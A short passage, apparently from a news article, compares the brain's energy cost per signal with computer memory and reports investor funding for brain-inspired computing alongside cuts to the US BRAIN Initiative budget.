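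According to the Stanford essay, sending a spike one centimetre along a fibre in the brain takes about 6 picojoules, only about a third of the 20 needed to fetch one bit from a memory chip of around 2010. The brain saves more energy by firing rarely and by using slower signals over short distances. An electrical signal inside a cell uses 0.023 picojoules to cross ten micrometres.

Investors are now funding attempts to reproduce this efficiency. Besides backing Flourish and LeCun's company, they put $475 million in December 2025 into Unconventional AI, which Naveen Rao had founded that year to build computers whose energy use is closer to the brain's.

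Zador and colleagues wanted governments to pay for a shared computing platform and basic research, and they counted on the results of the US BRAIN Initiative. But the initiative's annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Private investors may need patience, since 27 years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's paper and a network that could read postcodes.
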